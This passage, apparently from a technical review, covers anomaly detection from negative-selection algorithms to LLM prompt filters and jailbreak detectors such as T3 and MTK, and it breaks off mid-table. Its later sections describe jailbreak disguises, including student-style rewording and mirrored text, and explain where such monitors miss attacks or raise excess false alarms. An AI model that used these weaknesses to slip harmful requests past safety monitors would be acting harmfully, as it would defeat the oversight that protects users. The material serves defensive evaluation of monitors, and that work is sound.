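In early versions, every sphere had the same radius. *Anomaly detection using real-valued negative selection* (González and Dasgupta, 2003) generated artificial abnormal samples from normal ones alone, then trained an ordinary classifier on both. *Augmented Negative Selection Algorithm with Variable-Coverage Detectors* (Ji and Dasgupta, 2004) let the radius vary, so that a few large spheres could fill the open areas and small ones the gaps.

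Their program picks a random point in the cube. If a detector already covers the point, the program picks another point. Otherwise the point becomes the centre of a candidate detector, a sphere that grows until only a margin called the self-radius separates it from the nearest normal example. The margin leaves room for new normal items, which will probably lie close to old ones. A larger self-radius lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

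The program stops when 1/(1 − c) random points in a row fall inside existing detectors, where c is the target coverage. For 99% coverage, that is 100 points.

Ji and Dasgupta tested the method on a classic data set of irises, with four measurements per flower and 50 flowers from each of three species. With half of the *virginica* flowers as training data, the program needed an average of about 108 detectors. They caught 94% of the other two species and flagged 13% of the *virginica* flowers. An older form of real-valued negative selection with 1,000 detectors caught 97% but had a false-alarm rate of 33%.

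The coverage estimate is unreliable when the target is low. In *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) ran the program twice on the same nine two-dimensional points with a target of 80%, and got 26 detectors in one run and 11 in the other. With an 80% target, the program stops after only five covered points in a row, and detectors that cover 60% of the space will pass that test about 8% of the time. The program also repeats the test as it adds detectors, which gives it more chances to stop too early.

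### The volume of a ball

The volume of a ball of radius r in n dimensions is

V = π^(n/2) r^n / Γ(n/2 + 1),

where Γ is a function that extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers k. The largest ball that fits in the unit cube has a radius of 1/2. In ten dimensions, its volume is π⁵/(2¹⁰ · 5!), or about 306/122,880. The cube has a volume of 1 in any number of dimensions, so the ball fills 0.25% of it. The share falls quickly as dimensions are added:

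| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% |
| 41 | about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ % |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁸⁵ % |

The rest of the cube's volume is towards its corners. The centre of a face is always 1/2 from the middle of the cube, but a corner is √n/2 away, which is almost 16 in 1,000 dimensions.

Covering the cube with balls of this size would take at least 400 balls in ten dimensions, about 41 million in 20 and more than 10¹¹⁸⁶ in 1,000. Changing the shape of the detectors doesn't solve the problem. Cubic detectors fit together without gaps, but filling the unit cube with cubes of side 1/2 takes 2ⁿ of them in n dimensions, or about 10³⁰¹ in 1,000 dimensions.

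Larger spheres have a different problem, which is that a small change in radius can take a detector from covering almost none of the space to covering almost all of it. In 1,000 dimensions, two random points in the unit cube are nearly always about 12.9 apart, so a sphere of radius 12 around a random point contains about 0.01% of the cube, while a sphere of radius 14 contains almost all of it. *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems*, by Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, describes a related effect, in which 99.5% of a 50-dimensional ball's volume lies in the outer tenth of its radius.

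These figures rule out covering all of a thousand-dimensional space with randomly placed spheres of moderate size. They don't give the number of detectors a language-model monitor would need, because text embeddings don't fill a cube evenly.

### Comparisons in four dimensions

In a doctoral thesis, Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, compared Ji and Dasgupta's detectors with three methods that model self directly:

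- The self-detector puts a sphere of fixed radius around every normal example and flags any item outside all of them.
- The Parzen window puts a small bell-shaped curve on every normal example, adds the curves together to estimate how dense normal data are at each point, and flags items where the density is low.
- The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the normal examples. The user chooses the share of examples it may leave outside, and a formula called a kernel, which measures how similar two items are.

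The table shows results on the iris data when half of the normal species' samples were used for training. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. The negative selection results are Ji and Dasgupta's own.

| Normal species | Negative selection | Self-detector | Parzen window | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Setosa* | 100%, 1% | 100%, 2% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 6% |
| *Versicolor* | 88%, 8% | 92%, 4% | 79%, 3% | 91%, 9% |
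| *Virginica* | 94%, 13% | 94%, 10% | 80%, 12% | 79%, 10% |

The self-detector did slightly better than negative selection, and both generally did better than the two statistical methods. But the test included the training flowers, which a self-detector never flags, so its false-alarm rate on new flowers would be about twice the rate in the table.

Negative selection also did well at finding carriers of a rare genetic disorder from blood tests with four measurements each. Trained on a quarter of the normal patients, it caught 58% of the carriers with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. The self-detector caught 59%, but with a false-alarm rate of 5%. So storing detectors for non-self wasn't a serious handicap in four dimensions.

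### Comparison in 41 dimensions

For a harder test, Stibor and colleagues used a public collection of network connections from a 1999 data-mining contest. Each connection has 41 fields, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. They drew 20 random samples, each with 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks, and trained every method on the normal connections alone. These were the average results across the settings they tried:

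| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negative selection | 0.65–2.66% | 0% |
| Self-detector | 99.99–100% | 0% |
| Parzen window | 99.93% | 0% |
| One-class SVM | 99.78–99.87% | about 0.5–5% |

The study gives the SVM's lowest false-alarm rate as 0.5% in its text but 0.05% in its table. The 0.5% figure is more likely to be correct, because the SVM was set to leave out 0.5% of the normal examples.

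The false-alarm rates don't measure how the methods would handle new traffic, because the normal connections in the test were the same ones used for training. The smallest self-radius was 0.000005, so a self-detector with that setting flagged practically anything that wasn't identical to a stored connection, and it would probably flag a great many new harmless connections. About 99% of the attacks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic, so a method could score about 99% without detecting any other kind. The test is therefore weak evidence for the three successful methods, but stronger evidence against negative selection, which missed nearly all the attacks that a simple memory of normal traffic would have caught.

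### Why the spheres missed the attacks

The program stopped after an average of only 1.4 detectors because its estimate of coverage had already reached the 99% target. Stibor and colleagues argue that these detectors were huge spheres that covered some of the cube's corners but left most of its volume uncovered, and that the estimate was too rough to reveal this. They calculate that the estimate could be wrong by more than 65 percentage points.

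That calculation applies to a target of 80%, which requires only five points in a row, but the network test used a target of 99%, which requires 100. If the detectors had covered 95% of the cube, 100 random points in a row would have fallen inside them only 0.6% of the time. So the detectors probably covered nearly all of the cube, and the attacks were in the small part they left out.

This is likely because each sphere stops growing before it reaches the nearest normal example, so it can catch an attack only if the attack is closer to its centre than all 9,727 normal connections are. The one normal connection and one attack printed in the study both consist mostly of zeros. If that is typical, normal connections and attacks both lie near corners of the cube. In 41 dimensions, a random point is on average about 3.7 from any given corner but only about 2.6 from another random point. A sphere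 around a random point can therefore cover almost the whole cube before it gets near the normal connections or the attacks close to them.

If this explanation is right, the program met the wrong target. Like the 1994 formula for changed files, that target measured the chance of catching a random anomaly, and real attacks aren't random.

### Tuning without abnormal examples

Choosing the self-radius raises a separate problem. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, found that negative selection and the self-detector needed both normal and abnormal examples to reach high accuracy, while the one-class SVM needed only normal ones. If so, these immune-inspired detectors can't rely on benign examples alone in practice.

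In the thesis, Stibor increased the self-radius in steps of 0.01 and kept the value with the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. This required abnormal examples, because calculating a detection rate takes known anomalies. The best value also depended on the amount of training data. For the blood tests, it was 0.09 with a quarter of the normal patients and 0.06 with half of them, so a radius that suits one sample may not suit another.

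The SVM has a similar problem, because its results depended heavily on the kernel. With *versicolor* irises as the normal species, one common kernel caught about 91% of the other flowers, another caught 50% and a third caught almost none. On the blood tests, the kernel that had done best on the irises did worst, catching 45% of the carriers, while the simplest kernel caught 69% at about the same false-alarm rate. Someone with only normal examples would have had no direct way to tell which kernel to use.

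An operator can set the self-radius using only normal examples, by holding some out and choosing a radius that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate on them. This controls false alarms, but it doesn't show how many anomalies the detector will catch.

### The defenders' reply

Ji and Dasgupta (2006), in *Applicability issues of the real-valued negative selection algorithms*, replied that many of the reported problems came from improper use of the method or from difficulties that other methods share. They argued that negative selection is flexible because users can choose a distance measure that suits their data, and that no method suits every data set.

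The point about representation is a good one, because in the network test Stibor and colleagues turned categories such as connection type into whole numbers, which arbitrarily places some categories closer together than others. They also acknowledge that a different distance measure might help in high dimensions, but they know of no theory for choosing one.

The general difficulties of high-dimensional data are a less convincing explanation. The self-detector, the Parzen window and the SVM all used the same 41 numbers, and the first two used the same straight-line distance. High dimensions make distances harder to use, but only negative selection had to fill the empty space in this test.

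The critics' conclusions also became broader over time. In 2005, Stibor and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to conclude from their results that negative selection was unsuitable for high-dimensional data in general. In a 2006 thesis, Stibor declared the method inappropriate for anomaly detection altogether. The thesis's results in four dimensions don't support such a broad claim.

### Why modelling self is easier

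Novelty detection can still work in many dimensions, because real data usually occupy a very small part of the space. The 41 fields of a network connection don't vary independently. A connection that sends no data, for example, will have zeros in many fields at once.

Suppose normal items have 1,000 measurements but vary in only three independent ways, each over a range of 1. About 1,000 well-spaced examples would put one roughly every 0.1 along each of these three directions, and a detector could then flag anything too far from all of them. The number of examples needed depends on how many ways normal items vary, not on how many measurements each has. Negative detectors would instead have to fill the space in all 1,000 dimensions.

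For strings, a complete set of negative detectors gives the same ranking as a model of self, and a similar result holds for spherical detectors. If Ji and Dasgupta's spheres covered every point they were allowed to cover, they would flag nearly the same items as a self-detector with the same self-radius, which uses one sphere for each normal example. Negative selection only approximates the self-detector's boundary, and the approximation gets worse as dimensions are added.

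Stibor and colleagues therefore recommend modelling the normal data. Detectors that measure distances between text embeddings do this. They avoid the volume problem, but they still need a rule for how far from the normal examples is too far, and in which directions.

### When novelty detection is learnable

Other limits apply to every method trained only on normal data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), by Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues (a different group from that of *Immuno-VLM*), examines when such a method can be guaranteed to work. "Out-of-distribution" items are those unlike the data a detector was fitted to. The paper defines the problem as learnable if, with enough normal examples, a method's error approaches that of the best detector available to it, whatever the anomalies are.

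Zhen Fang and colleagues prove that no method can meet this standard if anomalies are allowed to overlap with normal data. Suppose some attacks look exactly like a common kind of harmless request. Whether to flag these requests depends on how many of them are attacks, which can't be learned from normal examples. The best detector can therefore differ between two situations with identical normal data, but a method trained only on that data has to produce the same detector for both.

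The guarantee can fail even when anomalies never overlap with normal data, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the method can choose only from detectors of limited complexity. There may then be no single detector that works best against every possible set of anomalies, and the normal examples can't show which set will occur.

The paper also shows that detection is learnable in some more restricted problems, for instance when there are finitely many possible inputs, anomalies never overlap with normal data, and the method can choose from almost every possible rule. Prompts of limited length meet the first condition, but there are so many of them that the guarantee has little practical value.

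Under these theorems, a benign-only detector may still catch a particular kind of misuse, but its success depends on an assumption about where the misuse will lie, and the normal data can't confirm that assumption.

### Searching for better positions

Two studies from 2026 try to improve on placing detectors at random. Gamberi and Bianchini (2026), in *Quantum Genetic Optimization for Negative Selection Algorithms in Anomaly Detection*, start from an earlier method that uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly scores a population of candidates, then combines and alters the best ones. In their version, each candidate detector comes from measuring a set of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The results are partly random, and after each round the program adjusts the qubits to make results like the best detector so far more likely.

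The test used 78,600 financial transactions from a virtual world, 6,495 of them labelled high-risk. Each transaction had 12 features and each feature took 16 qubits, so the full design needed 192 qubits, which were simulated on an ordinary computer. The quantum version caught more of the high-risk transactions than the ordinary genetic algorithm but raised more false alarms. A stricter matching distance reduced both false alarms and detections. The quantum version may therefore only offer a different trade-off between the two rates, rather than being a better detector.

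The method also uses labelled anomalies, so it isn't benign-only. It scores each candidate by the share of known high-risk transactions within a set distance of it, and the published steps never discard a candidate for matching normal transactions. A faster search wouldn't reduce the number of spheres needed to cover a high-dimensional space.

### Having a language model write the negatives

*Immuno-VLM*, the image system whose "antibodies" come from a language model's descriptions, uses knowledge about the world to place its detectors. Fang and colleagues argue that random negative examples are useless in an embedding space because they are nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to every known class.

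Orthogonality matters because of how the system is trained. A small added network adjusts each image's embedding, pulling it towards its own class and pushing it away from that class's antibodies. The push stops once the cosine similarity between image and antibody falls below a set margin, which worked best at 0.2. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, to any image. This is already below the margin, so the network learns almost nothing from it. The same happened with irrelevant descriptions, such as a toaster as a negative example for "dog".

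Fang and colleagues tested several sources of negative examples on ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen to fool image classifiers:

| Negative examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.668 |
| Random noise | 0.682 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.725 |
| Language model's descriptions, unfiltered | 0.798 |
| Filtered descriptions, with a separate threshold for each class | 0.834 |

An existing method that uses no negative examples and only measures how closely an image matches the known classes scored 0.745. Only well-chosen negatives therefore improved on a good model of self, while random ones did worse. Even the full system, when set to accept 95% of ordinary images, wrongly accepted 28.5% of the odd ones.

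The improvement came largely from the language model's prior knowledge of what anomalies look like. Fang and colleagues offer a proof that the system will reject unfamiliar images near a known class, but the proof assumes that an antibody already lies close to every such image. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the language model describes.

This makes *Immuno-VLM* more like the labelled classifiers that Anthropic trains on synthetic examples of misuse than like the thymus, which tests random receptors. A version for prompts would need a language model to generate harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. This could help a monitor catch attacks that nobody has tried yet, but only those similar to something the model can describe.

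## A prompt filter trained only on safe text

The spherical detectors failed in 41 dimensions because they had to fill the space around the normal data. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, model the normal data instead. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags any prompt that doesn't resemble them. They report that it outperforms guard models, which are classifiers trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations. T3 catches nearly all the harmful text in some collections but misses most of the harmful requests in several others. Even its good results don't show that it responds to harm, because the harmful and harmless texts in most tests came from different data sets.

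### Likely inputs that are not typical

An obvious way to detect unusual inputs is to train a model on normal data and flag inputs to which it assigns a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, examine a failure of this approach. An image model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs, even though the images it generated never looked like house numbers.

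A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with 90 heads, so getting 90 heads is about 5,000 times as likely as getting 100. A run of 100 heads would be suspicious, but a detector that flags only unlikely sequences would accept it.

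The sequences with about 90 heads form the typical set. In general, an input x belongs to the typical set if −log p(x), a measure of how surprising it is, lies within a small margin ε of its average value. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction, the condition becomes

½ |d − r²/σ²| ≤ ε,

where r is the distance from the centre. Typical points therefore lie in a thin shell at a distance of about σ√d. With 1,024 dimensions and σ = 1, more than 99% of samples are between 30 and 34 from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10²²² times the density at a distance of 32, but there is so little space near the centre that almost no samples fall there.

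Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flag inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. Their test judges a group of inputs by its average likelihood. With a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it caught 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten. It failed when the abnormal images had the same range of likelihoods as the normal ones. One model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters likelihoods so similar to those of clothing that the test flagged only 1% of them, even in groups of 25.

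### How T3 scores a prompt

Ganguly and colleagues apply typicality to text, but T3 measures where a prompt lies relative to its neighbours instead of calculating the prompt's likelihood.

First, three embedding models each turn the prompt into a point in space. For each embedding model, T3 draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbour. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, which reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch. Four features describe how these balls overlap with the points:

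| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt falls inside any safe prompt's ball |
| Density | How many of the safe prompts' balls contain the new prompt |
| Recall | What share of the safe prompts fall inside the new prompt's ball |
| Coverage | Whether at least one safe prompt falls inside the new prompt's ball |

Precision and recall have different meanings here from their usual ones in scoring a detector.

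Four features from three embedding models give 12 numbers for each prompt. T3 gets the same numbers for safe prompts by comparing one half of the safe set with the other. It then fits a model to them, either a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped curves) or a one-class SVM, and flags new prompts whose 12 numbers are unusual. This model avoids the volume problem because it works in 12 dimensions. It also needs little data, reaching an AUROC of around 0.9 with about 1,000 safe prompts.

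The safe prompts came from public collections. The main text of the paper lists three collections of instructions and questions for chatbots, but the appendix adds a fourth, hh-rlhf, which contains pairs of chatbot replies labelled by which one people preferred. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred replies include a lot of toxic content, such as lists of profanities. The "safe" set was therefore not entirely clean, which may have made some harmful text look typical to the filter.

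### Results on toxic text and harmful requests

The paper defines FPR@95 as a false-alarm rate, but its figures fit the other definition in use, the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. On the benchmark OR-Bench, for example, T3 scored 22.17%, which is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts. No whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives that percentage. The figures below are therefore almost certainly miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

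The table gives the better of T3's two versions on each test, along with the best result from a guard model or commercial moderation service and the best from an older out-of-distribution method:

| Test | T3 | Best guard model or service | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) | 90.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) | 87.9% |
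| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 15.8% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) | 97.5% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) | 93.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) | 92.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 59.0% | 78.0% (PolyGuard) | 71.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 78.5% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) | 87.5% |
| XSTest (harmful questions that resemble harmless ones) | 81.4% | 73.8% (Perspective API) | 78.1% |

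T3 did best on toxic text, where it beat every competitor on five of six collections. Of the six collections of harmful requests and questions, it had the lowest miss rate on three and the highest AUROC on only two, AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

These results conflict with Ganguly and colleagues' premise for T3, that adversarial prompts have to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That may be true of some jailbreaks, but a harmful request can be an ordinary English sentence. T3 missed more than half of the prompts in four of the six collections, and it did worst on XSTest, the collection whose harmful questions are meant to resemble harmless ones.

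The comparison with guard models also depends on how the scores were produced. Llama Guard normally gives a verdict of safe or unsafe, and its miss rate in this form is 100% on all the tests in the table. A model with only two answers can get this score even if it catches some unsafe prompts, because the miss rate is measured with 95% of safe prompts accepted. If the model flags even slightly more than 5% of safe prompts, the only way to accept 95% of them is to accept everything. The table instead uses a version that ranks prompts by the probability behind the verdict.

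The older methods did badly for a different reason. One uses Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average of the normal data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. On MaliciousInstruct, its AUROC was 0.22, far worse than guessing, so the harmful prompts were usually closer to the average than the safe ones. This resembles the house-number failure. The harmful requests may be near the average because they are short and plainly worded, while the safe collection is more varied. Flagging everything close to the average would catch them, but would probably also flag many plain harmless questions.

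T3's low miss rate also depended on its embedding models. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with larger embedding models, T3's miss rate on OffensEval rose from 2% to 31% with 4 billion parameters and to 28% with 8 billion. They stress that T3 still beat the older methods.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for a monitor. In the earlier example of a million conversations a day with 100 bad ones, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Even if T3 caught 98 of the bad conversations, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. The 5% applies to held-out prompts from the same collections as the training data, and real user traffic is likely to contain more harmless prompts that differ from that data.

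### Features that depend on the other prompts

Another problem is that two of the features, recall and coverage, use the new prompt's own ball, whose size depends on which other prompts are in the batch. In the tests, each benchmark supplied up to 10,000 harmful prompts, so a harmful prompt's nearest neighbours were probably similar harmful prompts. Its ball would then be small and contain few or no safe prompts, which makes the prompt look abnormal.

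A real attack would usually arrive among ordinary prompts. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the expected recall for a batch of n prompts is k/n if all prompts come from the same distribution. Their proof ranks one safe prompt and the other n − 1 prompts in the batch by distance from the prompt being scored. Each of these n prompts is equally likely to have any rank, so the safe prompt is among the nearest k with probability k/n.

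This argument holds wherever the scored prompt lies, as long as the other prompts are ordinary. The ball around a very strange prompt would be larger, but on average it would contain as many safe prompts as the ball around a normal one. Recall and coverage would therefore not help detect a single attack in an otherwise ordinary batch.

T3 would then have to rely on precision and density. When Ganguly and colleagues tested these two features alone on four sets of harmful text, the miss rate was 21–35%, compared with less than 2% for all four features together. The 21–35% range is a better guide to how T3 would perform on rare toxic messages, but not on the harder collections of harmful requests, which the comparison didn't include.

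The same issue affects the real-time version, which checks a model's replies as they are written and evaluates requests in batches of 32. In live use, nearly all of the 32 requests would usually be harmless. The version's speed is a practical advantage, as it added only 1.5–6% to the time a small model took to generate text in tests.

### Harm or a different kind of text

In most of the tests, the harmful examples came from a benchmark and the safe ones from Ganguly and colleagues' own collection, so the two groups differed in more than harmfulness. On the toxicity tests, T3 had its three lowest miss rates on collections of tweets, while its safe examples were mostly instructions to a chatbot. A detector could tell these apart by length, spelling or hashtags. Scoring inoffensive tweets from the same collections would be a simple control. If T3 flagged them nearly as often as the offensive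 ones, it would be detecting tweets rather than offensive content.

The tests on specialised subjects have the same weakness. T3 missed less than 1% of the prompts that broke rules about computer code or human resources, but it only had to distinguish them from general safe prompts. A change of subject can easily produce a high score. In another experiment, with mathematics problems as the safe set, nearly every method, including the older ones, could pick out text about philosophy, literature or cooking, often almost perfectly. This is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on topic, but it doesn't show that the methods can detect misuse, because off-topic text isn't necessarily harmful.

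The test on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, used labels that mix novelty with harm. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if the data set marked it as either harmful or adversarial, so T3 was scored as correct when it flagged harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. Even so, it missed 37% of the prompts counted as harmful in the human-labelled part of the collection.

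HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student, seems to be a harder test. T3 missed only two of 46 such prompts. But the safe examples came from a general collection of instructions, so T3 may have detected the student framing rather than the harmful intent. Testing T3 on harmless questions with the same framing would show whether it did.

Two other tests drew the safe and harmful text from the same source, and they gave opposite results. Ganguly and colleagues treated the replies people preferred in hh-rlhf as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and no method did much better than guessing. This is weak evidence against T3, because the two replies were often almost identical and a rejected reply isn't necessarily harmful.

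OR-Bench provides better evidence that T3 can detect harm. Its safe prompts sound alarming enough that language models sometimes refuse them. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.93 and missed 22% of the benchmark's harmful prompts. Llama Guard missed 15%, while two other guard models did worse than T3, with DuoGuard missing 44% and PolyGuard 53%.

However, Ganguly and colleagues used a different T3 model for this test, fitted to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result suggests that T3 can separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones if its safe set includes enough of the harmless ones. It doesn't show how many alarming but harmless prompts the general version would flag. If the reported figures are miss rates, it also doesn't support the paper's claim that T3 reduces mistaken refusals by 75%.

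The paper's mathematical results have a similar limit. They show that T3's features can reveal a difference between two distributions of text, whatever its cause. If a share α of harmful prompts lies outside the region that safe prompts occupy, the average value of the precision feature approaches 1 − α as the safe set grows. This feature can therefore detect only the share α, which depends on what attackers write.

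### Fourteen languages

Ganguly and colleagues also claim that T3, trained only on safe English text, detects harm in more than 14 languages. On one multilingual benchmark of toxic prompts, the one-class SVM version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages tested.

The appendix lists up to 800 harmful prompts for each language but no matching harmless text. The safe examples were 30,000 prompts from the OpenAssistant collection. A detector trained on English could score well by flagging everything in Polish or Japanese, so this test can't show whether the detector responds to harm or to language. The English result was just as good, so language can't explain all the scores, but as in the other toxicity tests, the harmful and safe examples came from different data sets.

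OpenAssistant's collection also contains prompts in many languages, and the appendix doesn't mention removing them. If they remained, language would be a less likely explanation for the scores, but T3 would not have been trained only on English. Either way, users who write in Polish would need to know how often T3 flags harmless Polish. Measuring this requires harmless Polish text, just as other researchers have used harmless Swahili text to test for false alarms.

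### Detectors that learn from plain harmful requests

Some detectors for "unseen" jailbreaks do learn from harmful examples. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* first trains a small classifier for each layer of the model, using 100 safe inputs and 100 plainly harmful ones. Each classifier estimates from the layer's activations how likely the input is to be unsafe. The paper then trains an autoencoder, which detects anomalies by reconstruction, on these estimates for 320 safe inputs.

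The detector is never trained on jailbreaks, but it has already learned which differences between inputs indicate harm, and its performance depends on this knowledge. When the developers removed the classifiers and gave the autoencoder the raw activations, performance fell more than in any of their other comparisons. Harmful inputs disguised by a jailbreak also tended to get estimates between those for safe and openly harmful inputs, so the jailbreak hid the harm only partly.

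The detector's average AUROC over six kinds of jailbreak was 0.97–0.98, depending on the model it monitored. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 49%, 76% and 72% of attacks on the three models. At that rate, it caught none of the MML attacks, which hide a request in mirrored text and a scrambled list of words, on any model, even though its AUROC for them was 0.88–0.96. The strict threshold missed them because some harmless inputs, including a request to write code that would reproduce a figure, got higher anomaly scores.

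This approach may be more practical than T3's, because companies already know many of the harms they want to prevent. The harmless questions mentioned earlier also provide better evidence that it doesn't flag prompts just for being new. But it is a weaker example of novelty detection. Its tests use new disguises for requests that would otherwise be openly harmful, and they don't show whether it would detect a kind of misuse unlike anything in its harmful examples.

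*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses "novel" in an even weaker sense. It trains a classifier on every known type of jailbreak except one, then measures how well the classifier detects the type left out. The classifier has therefore seen many jailbreaks, and the omitted type is new only to the extent that it differs from them.

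## Jailbreak detectors tested on real user traffic

A false-alarm rate measured on prompts like the training data, as T3's was, may not hold for real users' prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked this for five other jailbreak detectors, including Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), whose developers had reported excellent results a few months earlier. On real users' prompts, thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts usually flagged far more. With corrected thresholds, the detectors missed many jailbreaks they had previously caught.

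### Ranking a prompt at every layer

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector designed to work without any examples of jailbreaks. MTK compares the activations a new prompt produces at each layer of a language model with those of 1,600 reference prompts. Half are harmless, including 200 from OR-Bench that sound alarming. The other half are openly harmful requests from public collections such as AdvBench.

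MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and finds the positions of the k nearest harmless ones, where k is normally 10. The average of these positions is the prompt's rank at that layer:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ,

where mⱼ is the number of harmful reference prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. If the ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless, the rank is 5.5. If three harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, and no others come in between, it is 8.5.

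Zhang and colleagues expect a harmless prompt to have harmless neighbours in every layer. They expect a jailbreak to be close to harmful requests in some layers and then drift towards harmless ones, because its purpose has to be hidden for the model to comply. MTK fits an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data, to the ranks of harmless prompts. Unusual items tend to end up on their own after only a few splits, and MTK flags a prompt if its list of ranks does so.

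The isolation forest learns only from harmless prompts, but the ranks it uses depend on the harmful ones. Without the 800 harmful prompts, every rank would be 5.5 and MTK could not tell prompts apart. MTK therefore needs harmful examples, though not jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues also built their test jailbreaks from AdvBench requests, so some reference prompts may closely resemble the requests hidden in the attacks.

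In their tests, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.94 over ten kinds of jailbreak and four models. It beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. On Llama-2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks made with an automated method called GCG while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. With the same threshold, it flagged 2% of the prompts from OR-Bench, which are harmless but sound alarming. The rate may be higher for other prompts of this kind, because a quarter of the harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench. With stricter thresholds, MTK caught 74% of the GCG attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 19% at 0.1%.

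### Thresholds from curated prompts

The 5% false-alarm rate was measured on Dolly, a collection of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks. Tehabsim and colleagues first roughly reproduced this result. With a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts, MTK caught 93% of the GCG attacks on Llama-2 and flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts.

With the same kind of threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the model. ToxicChat contains real users' messages to a chatbot. In the earlier example of a million conversations a day, that would mean 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms instead of 50,000.

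The other four detectors work in different ways:

- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces, which describe how training on it would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations resemble those that accompany a refusal.
- The linear probe is an ordinary classifier trained on the activations of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts, labelled harmless or harmful.
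- Windowed perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a language model, a section at a time. It needs no examples of harm.

GradSafe, the probe and windowed perplexity exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with all four models, and HiddenDetect exceeded it with three. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

Chance could explain part of the excess, since a threshold set on only 200 prompts is imprecise. But Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. They also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, and the false-alarm rate stayed lower than with the Dolly threshold. Misuse hidden among the supposedly harmless prompts doesn't seem to explain the result either, because removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs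 of a jailbreak made little difference.

More likely, Dolly prompts are unusually easy to recognise as normal. Some of the harmless reference prompts for MTK and the probe also came from Dolly, so other Dolly prompts got low scores and the threshold was too low for prompts from other sources. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

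The same problem occurs outside jailbreak detection. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a detector that compares the text of AI agents' replies, with a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. After the wording of the tasks and the format of the source material were changed, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

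### Detection after recalibration

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate close to its target, but the detection rate fell. On Llama-2, for example, MTK had caught 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, at the price of flagging 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 57%. These are MTK's results on all four models, averaged over twelve families of attack:

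| Model | False alarms with Dolly threshold | AUROC | Detection, 5% target | Detection, 1% target |
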